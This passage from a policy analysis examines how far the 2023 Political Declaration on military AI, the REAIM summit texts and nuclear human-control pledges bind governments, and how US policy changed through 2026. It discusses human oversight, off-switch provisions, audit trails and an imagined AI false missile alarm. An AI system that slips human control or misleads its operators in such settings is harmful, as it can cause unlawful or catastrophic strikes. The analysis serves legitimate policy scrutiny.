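The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of them. States should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI lawful (B). Senior officials should "effectively and appropriately" oversee systems with high-consequence applications (C). Personnel should exercise appropriate care (E) and have enough training to make appropriate judgments (G). Testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" (I), and there should be appropriate safeguards against failure (J). A standard that rises with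 the stakes suits a text this broad, but each endorsing state decides for itself how high the stakes are and how much care is needed.

Suppose two air forces buy the same target-recognition software. One tests it for months in fog, at night and against decoys, and the other watches an afternoon's demonstration in good weather. Both report appropriate and rigorous testing. Most engineers would believe only the first air force, but the Declaration does not appoint anyone to make that judgment. Courts can apply equally vague standards, such as reasonable care, because a judge hears evidence and can compare the case with earlier ones. The Declaration's vagueness would be less of a problem if endorsing states had agreed on someone to judge their claims in this way.

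The drafters' commentary fills some gaps but opens others. On measure C, Steene and Jenks point out that senior oversight applies to the development and deployment of a system but not to its use, which they leave to measures B, E and G. They do not define "high-consequence". To explain appropriate care, they cite a 2022 Pentagon strategy under which staff consider risks from the outset and try to reduce them, while still allowing development "at the pace the Department needs", so on that reading the schedule limits how much care staff can take.

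The word "relevant" limits whose conduct counts. Steene and Jenks defend its use in measure E by arguing that different people build, deploy and use a system, and that not everyone in a defence ministry does any of these things. That is true, but the word also lets the ministry decide who is relevant. The ministry could include or exclude a company's engineers, who may have made most of the choices that matter.

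Measure F requires only that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" be able to audit its military AI. The state may show its records to foreign inspectors, allies, or its own parliament, courts and civilian audit office, but it does not have to, so the measure gives other states no way to check its defense ministry. The measure can still help the ministry control its contractors, because a ministry that bought a targeting system from a company that refused to reveal its data sources would be in breach.

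"Unintended" occurs in measures D and J. Under D, states should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks say "minimise" because nobody can eliminate bias altogether, and "unintended" because some bias is deliberate. Their example is promotion software that favours air-defence officers or people with language skills because the service is short of them. That bias is harmless, but the exemption also covers harmful bias. If an army set its targeting software to treat every man of fighting age in a district as a combatant, the bias would be intended and D would not apply, although the law of armed conflict still would, as it did before the Declaration. J has the same limit, because it covers machines that fail or behave in ways their owners did not want, and not machines that work as a reckless owner intended.

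Among the six follow-up pledges, an outsider could most easily check the promise to make the commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation. A government can choose how much to publish, but publishing nothing would hardly count as releasing information. The remaining pledges are to support other appropriate efforts, keep talking, refine the measures and promote them to other countries. Only a government that stopped taking part altogether would clearly break these.

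### What changed between February and November 2023

American officials deleted the clause on nuclear weapons and moved a promise of continued discussions into the follow-up pledges. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, thought they had abandoned that promise, but they had instead removed a sentence in the February text saying that the discussions should cover how to apply the practices when governments sell military AI abroad.

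*State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, lists the original practices, several of which were firmer than the November versions. States were to take "effective" steps to ensure that they would "only" use military AI lawfully, have senior officials oversee "all" high-consequence systems, and publish their principles as well as adopt them. The November text changed "effective" to "appropriate" and dropped "only", "all" and "publish". The pledge to release information partly makes up for the removal of "publish".

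Some changes strengthened the declaration. The introduction to the U.S. State Department's February version required the use of AI in armed conflict to accord with humanitarian law. The November introduction requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law, which also covers peacetime activities such as surveillance. Depp also welcomed the new mention of automation bias and the requirement that systems be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable by them. He considered every change except the nuclear one either a step forward or very minor.

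The off-switch provision changed substantially between the February and November texts. Under the February text, states were supposed to design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaved. An inspector could have asked to see this work, and a drone that nobody could recall or disable after launch would have been a breach. In the November text, the ability to respond to misbehavior, for example by deactivating the system, is only one example of a possible safeguard. The same drone can now comply if its owner considers a short battery life and a confined target area safe enough. There may be good engineering reasons for the change. A torpedo out of radio contact cannot receive an order to stop, and a link that lets its owner disable a weapon may let an enemy do so too. Still, the change removed the clause in the general text that came closest to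 describing a physical feature a weapon must have.

The other significant loss was in measure E, which in February included "appropriate levels of human judgment" as part of appropriate care. Without that phrase, the word "human" does not appear in the ten measures. The introduction still refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control", and the measures still concern personnel who use judgment. But fielding a weapon that picks its own targets would not contradict any of the measures, provided that the government had tested the weapon, trained its operators and defined its use.

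The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) argued that the February version's breadth was a strength because many countries should be able to agree to it easily. Breadth did help win support, but only after American officials had loosened the wording further, so the countries endorsed a weaker text than the February version.

### The three summit documents

The wording of the REAIM documents became more practical from one summit to the next. In the 25 points of the Hague Call to Action, which the Government of the Netherlands published, the supporters mostly acknowledge, recognise, welcome or invite. Their main promise about their own military conduct is to "work to ensure" that people remain accountable for decisions they make with the help of AI. They also stress the importance of human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". These constraints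 are a real problem for anyone supervising fast software, but the clause includes no remedy.

The Seoul Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) states the point about responsibility more strongly, with supporters acknowledging that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". An outsider could see at least one kind of breach. If a defence minister, questioned about a strike on a hospital, said that the software had chosen the target and nobody was to blame, that would publicly contradict the Blueprint. A government could avoid this simply by naming an officer as responsible. The Blueprint also mentions human judgment and control over the use of force, but calls only for "appropriate human involvement". In three of the twenty points, supporters "commit" themselves to further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue.

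The A Coruña document from REAIM includes steps that a defence ministry could put on a checklist. It says governments should conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails throughout a system's life, and have ways to report incidents. It also encourages each government to name a national contact, such as a chief responsible AI officer. One paragraph says that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but then makes the nature and degree of human involvement depend on context, function, training, fatigue, risks and benefits. A commander who approved a software-generated target in ten seconds could cite at least one of these factors to defend the decision.

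Audit trails would be a useful basis for verification, since an investigator could use them to reconstruct what a system had recommended and who had approved it, but the document does not say who may read them. It also lists voluntary confidence-building measures, including visits to facilities. Governments need only explore opportunities for visits "where feasible and consistent with national security", so a state could refuse every request and still comply. All of this is framed as an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", so even the checklist items are recommendations rather than commitments.

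### The nuclear wording

There is no official explanation on record for the removal of the nuclear clause from the Declaration. Steene, who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks comment on each paragraph of the revised text without mentioning that the clause existed. Depp agrees with Palayer and Bruun that signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons, but does not name a source, so this remains an outside account of a private negotiation. The disarmament proviso in the Seoul Blueprint makes this account credible.

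The wording was already in circulation. The three-power working paper dates from 29 July 2022. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of American nuclear policy, contains a similar sentence. The public version of that review came out on 27 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a summary for legislators. Later texts changed the verb, the human role or the scope.

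| Text | Strength of the commitment | Human role | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power paper, July 2022 | "we will maintain" | Control and involvement | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The US "will maintain" | A human "in the loop" | The same actions, for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use |
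| Political Declaration, February 2023 | "States should maintain" | Control and involvement | As in the three-power paper |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No clause | – | – |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | "especially crucial to maintain" | Control and involvement | As in the three-power paper |
| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | "affirmed the need to maintain" | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
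| A Coruña document, February 2026 | No clause | – | – |

The Hague Call to Action had no nuclear clause either. The commitment became weaker in later versions of the wording. In 2022 three governments said what they would do. The Seoul version described what is crucial without specifying who must act. In Lima the two presidents affirmed the need for human control, which is slightly weaker than promising to maintain it, though it would be odd for a president to affirm that need and then claim to be free to abandon human control.

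RSIS attributes the silence on nuclear weapons at A Coruña to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept conditions, but this does not fit everyone who signed. France and Britain had helped to write the earlier wording and accepted it again in Seoul, where Pakistan also accepted it. All three are on the A Coruña list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They may have objected to the binding commitment that the Global Commission had proposed, or the organisers may have left the subject out because they wanted a document about procedures. The omission does not cancel the earlier clause, because the A Coruña text expressly builds on the Seoul Blueprint, but it leaves the newest REAIM document with nothing on nuclear weapons to develop.

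The largest difference in the table is between the Seoul and Lima scopes. Informing a nuclear decision includes detecting a launch, interpreting the sensor data, and telling a leader what it means. Executing one includes authenticating the order, transmitting it, and firing the missiles. The Seoul wording covers the critical parts of the whole process, while the Lima wording covers only the decision itself. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) does not mention warning systems or specify where the decision begins.

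American officials did not always distinguish between the two scopes. At a press briefing before the Lima meeting, reported in Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*, the State Department's Paul Dean said that Washington had publicly committed, with Britain and France, that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being". That joint commitment was the broad one. Dean may have been simplifying for journalists, but if officials summarise the broad promise as the narrow one, they may also apply it that way.

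The broad wording has its own problems. Nobody has said which actions are "critical". A government could say that its AI analysis is not critical because a radar operator confirms the result. "Involvement" might mean a team of analysts checking the raw data or one tired officer pressing a key. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) therefore calls on governments to investigate how much control is necessary and to set clear red lines for the extent and type of AI in nuclear systems.

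### A false alarm

An imaginary case illustrates the differences. An American AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports, with 98 per cent confidence, that two hundred missiles are on their way. There are no missiles; the software has misread sunlight on high cloud. Officers at the warning centre look at the display and pass the report on. The president believes it and orders a retaliatory strike. Crews authenticate the order and launch.

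The first step is plausible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects AI to enter the American nuclear forces initially through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, and lists automation bias and model hallucinations among the hazards. *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, says a president could have as little as ten minutes between the first warning and the explosions. The Department of Defense's review implies that the president need not decide that quickly. It says that the United States has redundant sensors, keeps forces that can survive an initial attack, and does not rely on launching while under attack. But it also says that the United States keeps the capability to launch under attack, and the case requires only that one president use it.

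The Lima statement has probably not been breached, because a human with full authority to refuse decided to use nuclear weapons. Its wording does not address the quality of the information behind that decision. It would therefore be hard to convince either government that a leader who acts on a machine's false picture is not really in control, though the argument has some ethical force. American law may also permit this use of AI. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets the defence act for fiscal 2025 as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

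Under the wording of the three-power paper, which the February Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint repeat, the answer depends on what happened at the warning centre. Recognising an attack is surely critical to informing a decision to retaliate. If the software had sent its report straight to the president, with nobody examining the data, the United States would have broken the commitment on any fair reading. In this case, officers were involved. If they could inspect the data, question the result and hold it back, they also had some control, even if they used it badly. If they had twenty seconds and a screen showing only the confidence figure, it is hard to say they controlled anything. A government lawyer would point to the officers' presence, and the wording does not settle the dispute. The Nuclear Posture Review's "in the loop" is even easier to satisfy.

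The November Declaration also applies, although it has no nuclear clause, because an early-warning system is a military AI capability with high consequences. A false alarm would not in itself break any of the ten measures, which concern the care a state takes rather than the result. But if the Pentagon had never tested the software against sunlit cloud, or had never taught the officers about automation bias, it would have a poor defence under measure I or G. The Declaration's general text may therefore cover negligence that Lima does not. Under the Hague and Seoul documents, the president and the officers remain responsible, as they would be anyway. The A Coruña paragraph on decision support might apply if the officers had in practice let the software replace their judgment, but its list of contextual factors would give the government many grounds to contest this.

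In the three-power paper, the three governments also said that their procedures give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis to learn the facts and weigh their options. This promise is not about AI, but it addresses the danger more directly. Ten minutes is arguably not sufficient, whether the false report comes from a neural network or a faulty radar. With an hour, the president could have waited for a second type of sensor to contradict the first. "Sufficient" is as vague as "appropriate", but a minimum number of minutes would at least be a definite rule.

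To break the Lima affirmation clearly, a government would have to let a machine order the launch by itself. That act is specific enough to make Lima the sharpest prohibition in any of the texts, though it covers very little. Even so, a leader who switches on a system that will retaliate automatically if the capital is destroyed might claim to have made the decision in advance. Depp expected Russia to resist a common rule because, in his words, it champions systems that "blur the line of human control". Before a launch, an outsider would also have no obvious way to tell an automatic system from one that waits for a person.

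The table applies the three tests to the main clauses. "Outsider" here means another government or an independent expert without access to classified records.

| Clause | Does it rule out a specific act? | Could a government break it on any fair reading? | Could an outsider see the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration A: adopt and implement the principles | No | Yes, by doing nothing | Partly, from a lack of published policy |
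| B: appropriate steps towards lawful use | No | Yes, by taking no steps | Rarely |
| C: senior oversight of high-consequence systems | No, since nobody has defined them | Yes, if no senior official was involved | Rarely |
| D: minimise unintended bias | No | Only by making no effort | Rarely |
| E: appropriate care | No | Only by gross carelessness | Perhaps after an accident |
| F: audit by the state's own defence personnel | In part: developing systems they cannot examine | Yes | Only through a leak or a supplier |
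| G: training | In part: use by untrained personnel | Yes | Rarely |
| H: explicit, well-defined uses | In part: systems with no stated purpose | Yes | Sometimes, from contracts and public documents |
| I: appropriate and rigorous testing | In part: fielding untested systems | Yes | Perhaps after an accident |
| J: appropriate safeguards | No | Only by having none | Perhaps after an accident |
| Follow-up pledge to release information | In part: complete silence | Yes | Yes |
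| Other follow-up pledges | No | Only by ceasing to take part | Partly, from attendance and statements |
| February 2023 off-switch, later an example only | Yes: systems that nobody can disengage or deactivate | Yes | Only by examining or testing the system |
| Hague: humans remain responsible and accountable | No | Yes, by refusing all responsibility | Yes, if it did so publicly |
| Seoul: human control of actions informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes: full automation of a critical step | Yes, though "critical" and "involvement" are open to dispute | No |
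| A Coruña: decision support should not replace judgment | In part: automatic approval | Yes, in extreme cases | Rarely |
| A Coruña: keep audit trails | In part: operating without records | Yes | Only if the government opened them |
| A Coruña: voluntary visits and exchanges | No | No | There would be no breach to see |
| Lima: human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes: a machine deciding to launch | Yes | No |

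## Whether governments have acted on what they declared

The United States had rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years before it asked other governments to endorse the Political Declaration, so it is hard to tell what the Declaration changed. When a Pentagon office tests its weapons carefully, for example, it may be keeping a promise from 2023 or following a procedure from 2012. A policy can be credited to a statement only if it came later, added something, and had some traceable link to the statement. Few American policies meet these criteria, and since January 2026 the Trump administration has dropped or reopened several of them.

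### The older American rules

In November 2012, Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as some guided missiles, engages only targets that a person has selected. The others are autonomous, though a person monitors some of them and can call off an attack. Designers of all these weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials wrote in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, and that a commander could exercise judgment by deciding when and where to use a weapon without controlling it by hand.

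The directive also sets up a senior review. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces can field it, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

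Several of the Declaration's measures closely resemble rules that were already in the directive when the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit.

| Measure in the Declaration | Corresponding rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| C: senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Senior officials approve a weapon before development and again before fielding |
| E: personnel exercise appropriate care | Commanders and operators use weapons "with appropriate care" and within the law of war |
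| G: personnel understand what a system can and cannot do | Operators have adequate training and doctrine on the weapon's limits |
| I: rigorous testing, including of systems that keep learning | Testers use realistic conditions and an adapting enemy, and test again if the software changes |
| J: safeguards such as deactivation | A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area stops or asks the operator |

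The January revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems changed little of substance. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that it kept the requirement for appropriate care. According to Breaking Defense, the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limitations. In *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, Vergun quoted Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's head of policy, as saying that the Declaration "builds on these efforts". The Declaration may still have changed conduct in countries that had no such rules.

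Outsiders can read the American review procedure but cannot see how it is applied. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). As of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that could act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy tell their crews to use them that way. New orders could therefore change a weapon's category without any change to the machine.

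Congress has gained more access to information than the public has. It created three reporting duties in successive defence authorization acts, the yearly laws that set policy for the Pentagon. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, report to them annually until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify them of any waiver. The waiver notice must include a rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. These duties have added to oversight since the Declaration. But legislators attached the waiver duty to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", with no evident link to what the State Department had told other governments.

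The directive also leaves a gap that the Declaration was supposed to cover. It applies only to weapons and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so software that recommends a target to an officer is mostly outside its scope.

### The 2024 memorandum and the nuclear provision

President Biden partly filled this gap with a national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the accompanying framework, which required agencies to combine oversight with "rigorous testing and assurance" when they used AI to estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike. Agencies also had to manage the risks of other high-impact uses, unless they obtained a yearly waiver. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that agencies would largely decide for themselves how to reduce the risks, which is also the main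 weakness of the Declaration.

Unlike the Declaration, the framework prohibited some uses outright, with no waivers. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had said that a human would stay "in the loop" for both informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions, and one of the framework's prohibitions made this an order to agencies. The framework was issued 23 days before the Lima meeting, so Biden promised Xi less there than his own government already required.

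Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 then declared it American policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision.

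This provision probably had domestic origins, though Lima could have influenced it. Encode says it worked on the section with staff of the House and Senate armed services committees and led a coalition in support. Members of both parties had also tried in 2023 to keep AI out of launch decisions. The House Armed Services Committee released the bill about three weeks after the Lima meeting, and Nextgov/FCW's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to a policy that Biden and China shared. The Lima affirmation may have made the provision easier to pass, but nobody involved has credited it.

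Section 1638 is weak for a law. Its official heading, as recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase legislators use for opinions. It also covers less of the chain than the October framework, because its clause on positive human action applies to carrying out a decision but not to informing one. But a president cannot rescind it, an advantage that became important in 2026.

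### What the Trump administration changed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged his department to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", in a memorandum described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 9 January he also ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This order is in tension with measure H of the Declaration, under which military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses. The Pentagon could answer that a contract sets the outer limit and each programme then defines its own use, but that would satisfy H only if the programmes do define their uses.

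The order led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

The government has a serious argument that commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders, and that an army relying on software in a war needs to know the supplier will not switch it off. But "lawful" is a loose limit for autonomous weapons, since American law and policy do not prohibit them. The Pentagon did not break the Declaration by demanding the change, because the Declaration does not rule out such weapons or deal with suppliers' terms. Still, the firmest restriction in the dispute was in a company's contract, not in anything the government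 had declared.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to prevent companies from disabling or degrading AI systems that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), officials said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers.

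Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and its ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch, because Section 1638 still applies and Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, which might contain a similar ban. But a clear public order is gone, and people outside the government cannot know whether the annex replaces it.

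The memorandum keeps much of the language of responsible AI. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Commanders remain accountable, and agencies must write a training curriculum and standard testing methods within 120 days. These requirements overlap with the Declaration's measures on training, testing and safeguards, although Trump did not refer to the Declaration. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the civil liberties group EPIC calls the memorandum's treatment of rights mere "lip service" and says it gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the memorandum as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on privately owned technology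 rather than as deregulation.

Funding for testing may matter more than the wording of the requirement to test. The Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting its office for operational testing by two-thirds. A requirement for rigorous testing is much less effective if there are few independent testers.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and told it to review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops (Gallego 2026). He was still waiting for a reply when he spoke to NOTUS. Michael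 Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work.

The Pentagon told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. If that is the policy, it is stricter than the directive, which has a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon may have been describing its current practice, which it could relax without changing the directive.

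In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill would also give the senior review a basis in law and require that operators have a way to supervise a weapon and intervene. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and store reports of failures and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion but included a programme for reporting AI incidents. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage. If they passed, they would be far more exact than the Declaration, but they would stem from unease about the administration's changes rather than a wish to carry out a promise to other states.

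### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, describes the command's purpose as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services.

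Vincent (2026) obtained the Pentagon's timetable for the new command and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October. Such a command needs authorization from Congress, but the two officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress passed no legislation. Congress may well authorize one, since the Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

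Buying more drones does not contradict the Declaration, and a single headquarters might apply training and testing rules more consistently than several competing programmes. But in the mission statement Vincent quotes, officials promise to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems and do not mention testing or human judgment. The senior review was designed for a modest number of major weapons. If the command succeeds, the same few officials could have to review many more systems, each with software that changes every few weeks, which would give them a strong incentive to use waivers. The new duty to notify Congress of waivers would give legislators some warning if this happened.

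### The strikes on Iran

The war with Iran is the first large American campaign that can be examined for the declared practices. The United States began Operation Epic Fury in late February 2026, and NOTUS reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces struck a girls' school by mistake because a target list labelled it as a military facility. The label was reportedly based on outdated data.

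A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Checking each target could have taken longer, since many people work in parallel and staff may prepare targets months ahead. Still, this pace shows why approval alone is a poor measure of control. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough, because AI is taking on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

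The school strike has several possible explanations, and public reports do not establish which is right. Software may have proposed the school from an old database, and an officer may have trusted it too readily. That would raise questions under the Declaration's measures on care, training and automation bias. Alternatively, human analysts may have put the school on a list years earlier, with AI playing no part in the mistake. That would be a serious targeting failure, but it would show little about whether governments kept their promises on AI.

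To decide, an investigator would need to know when someone last updated the entry for the school, whether the software showed that date, and what the approving officer checked. The Pentagon may have all this information. Trump had not yet rescinded the 2024 framework when the strikes took place, so the rule on testing AI that estimates civilian casualties presumably still applied. The public does not know whether anyone followed it. Outsiders can conclude only that formal human approval, if it took place, did not prevent the error.

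### Other endorsing states and China

Evidence of what the endorsing states have done together since their first plenary in March 2024 is limited. UN Web TV carries a 72-minute recording of an undated side event on how endorsing states were "putting principles into action". The organisers offered expert exchanges, shared best practices and help for states with less capacity, but in their description they did not name a government that had changed a procedure or mention any national reports. The event shows that some endorsing states did more than sign, but not that the Declaration's working groups still meet or that governments have published the information on implementation they promised.

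In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, an internal rulebook on dependable AI that provides for senior officers responsible for AI in the main parts of the organisation. This is close to the Declaration's measure on adopting principles. But as in the United States, the domestic policy came before the international commitment. The rulebook implements a policy and a set of ethical principles that the ministry published in June 2022, eight months before the Declaration.

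The most visible work of the Netherlands and South Korea has been diplomatic, including the REAIM summits and the Global Commission. This work helps spread the norms, but it does not show how Dutch or Korean engineers test a targeting system. Both governments, like Britain and China, also sent their views to Guterres for the United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The report reproduces replies received from 31 states by 11 April 2025. The United States is not among them, although it had persuaded 57 other governments to promise openness about their military AI.

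China's official position is also older than the statements. In a December 2021 position paper, China told the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that weapon systems using AI should remain under human control. Its support for the Hague document and the Lima affirmation fits that position, so that support is not good evidence that the statements changed Chinese policy.

Much less is known about what the Chinese armed forces do. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, so the government clearly expects its forces to use AI. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump accused unnamed competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gave no example and was arguing for faster American adoption. China has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, which names reviewers and sets out a procedure for waivers.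 It might have strict classified rules, and its units might ignore them.

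## Whether the major powers still support the commitments

Outsiders can see little of how armed forces use AI, but they can see which documents governments endorse and how they vote. By that measure, the United States has moved furthest from its earlier support. In 2024 it endorsed the Seoul Blueprint and voted for a UN resolution on military AI, but it has since voted against the UN's follow-up and declined to endorse the next REAIM document. China still talks about human control but has joined few of the texts. Britain and France have supported the general texts but opposed a UN resolution on nuclear weapons, even though it quoted their own policy.

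A government that refuses to endorse a declaration may have given up the norm, or it may still accept the norm but dislike the forum, the sponsors or a particular paragraph. Diplomats can move the negotiation to another forum, but that won't help if the government no longer accepts the norm.

### The American reversal at the United Nations

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought a resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote but resolutions are not legally binding. Resolution 79/239 encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts,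 Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour.

A year later, the same two sponsors introduced resolution 80/58. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote on 1 December 2025 as 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The United States also voted against the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, which it had supported in 2024. That resolution, 80/57, passed by 164 votes to 6, and China was one of 7 states that abstained.

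Resolution 80/58 had little practical content. The Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where states could discuss Guterres's report with one another and with companies, academics and campaigners. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, adds that the UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly that autumn. Palayer, Bruun and Boulanin saw the decision as a possible step towards the "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI that Guterres had recommended.

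In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, American delegates objected that this might lead to a global regime with central control over AI and over American troops. They said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but they did not object to careful testing or human responsibility. They called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI and pointed out that its armed forces had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

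The delegates also said that they welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN. They did not mention the Political Declaration, an American initiative of that kind with 58 endorsing states at the last count. The omission suggests that the administration sees responsible use as an American achievement rather than an obligation to other governments, though it does not amount to withdrawing from the declaration. A government can change its own standard whenever it likes, as Trump did in June 2026 when he replaced Biden's memorandum.

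Palayer, Bruun and Boulanin attribute the change of vote on autonomous weapons partly to the new administration, but also to rising geopolitical tension and national objections to the text. Klare links the American votes to Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The change of president seems to explain most of the shift, because the sponsors and the subjects had stayed the same. The United States was opposing a slightly bigger step than the one it had supported, since the Assembly was now arranging meetings on military AI and no longer just collecting opinions, but these were only three days of informal talks.

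Other governments did not follow the United States. Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, co-sponsored resolution 80/58, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a similar level of support for the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons. Some of this broad support is probably shallow. Only 31 states sent Guterres their views for his 2025 report on military AI, compared with 73 for his 2024 report on autonomous weapons. Many governments that vote to hold discussions may not yet have a position to present.

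### Fewer names at A Coruña

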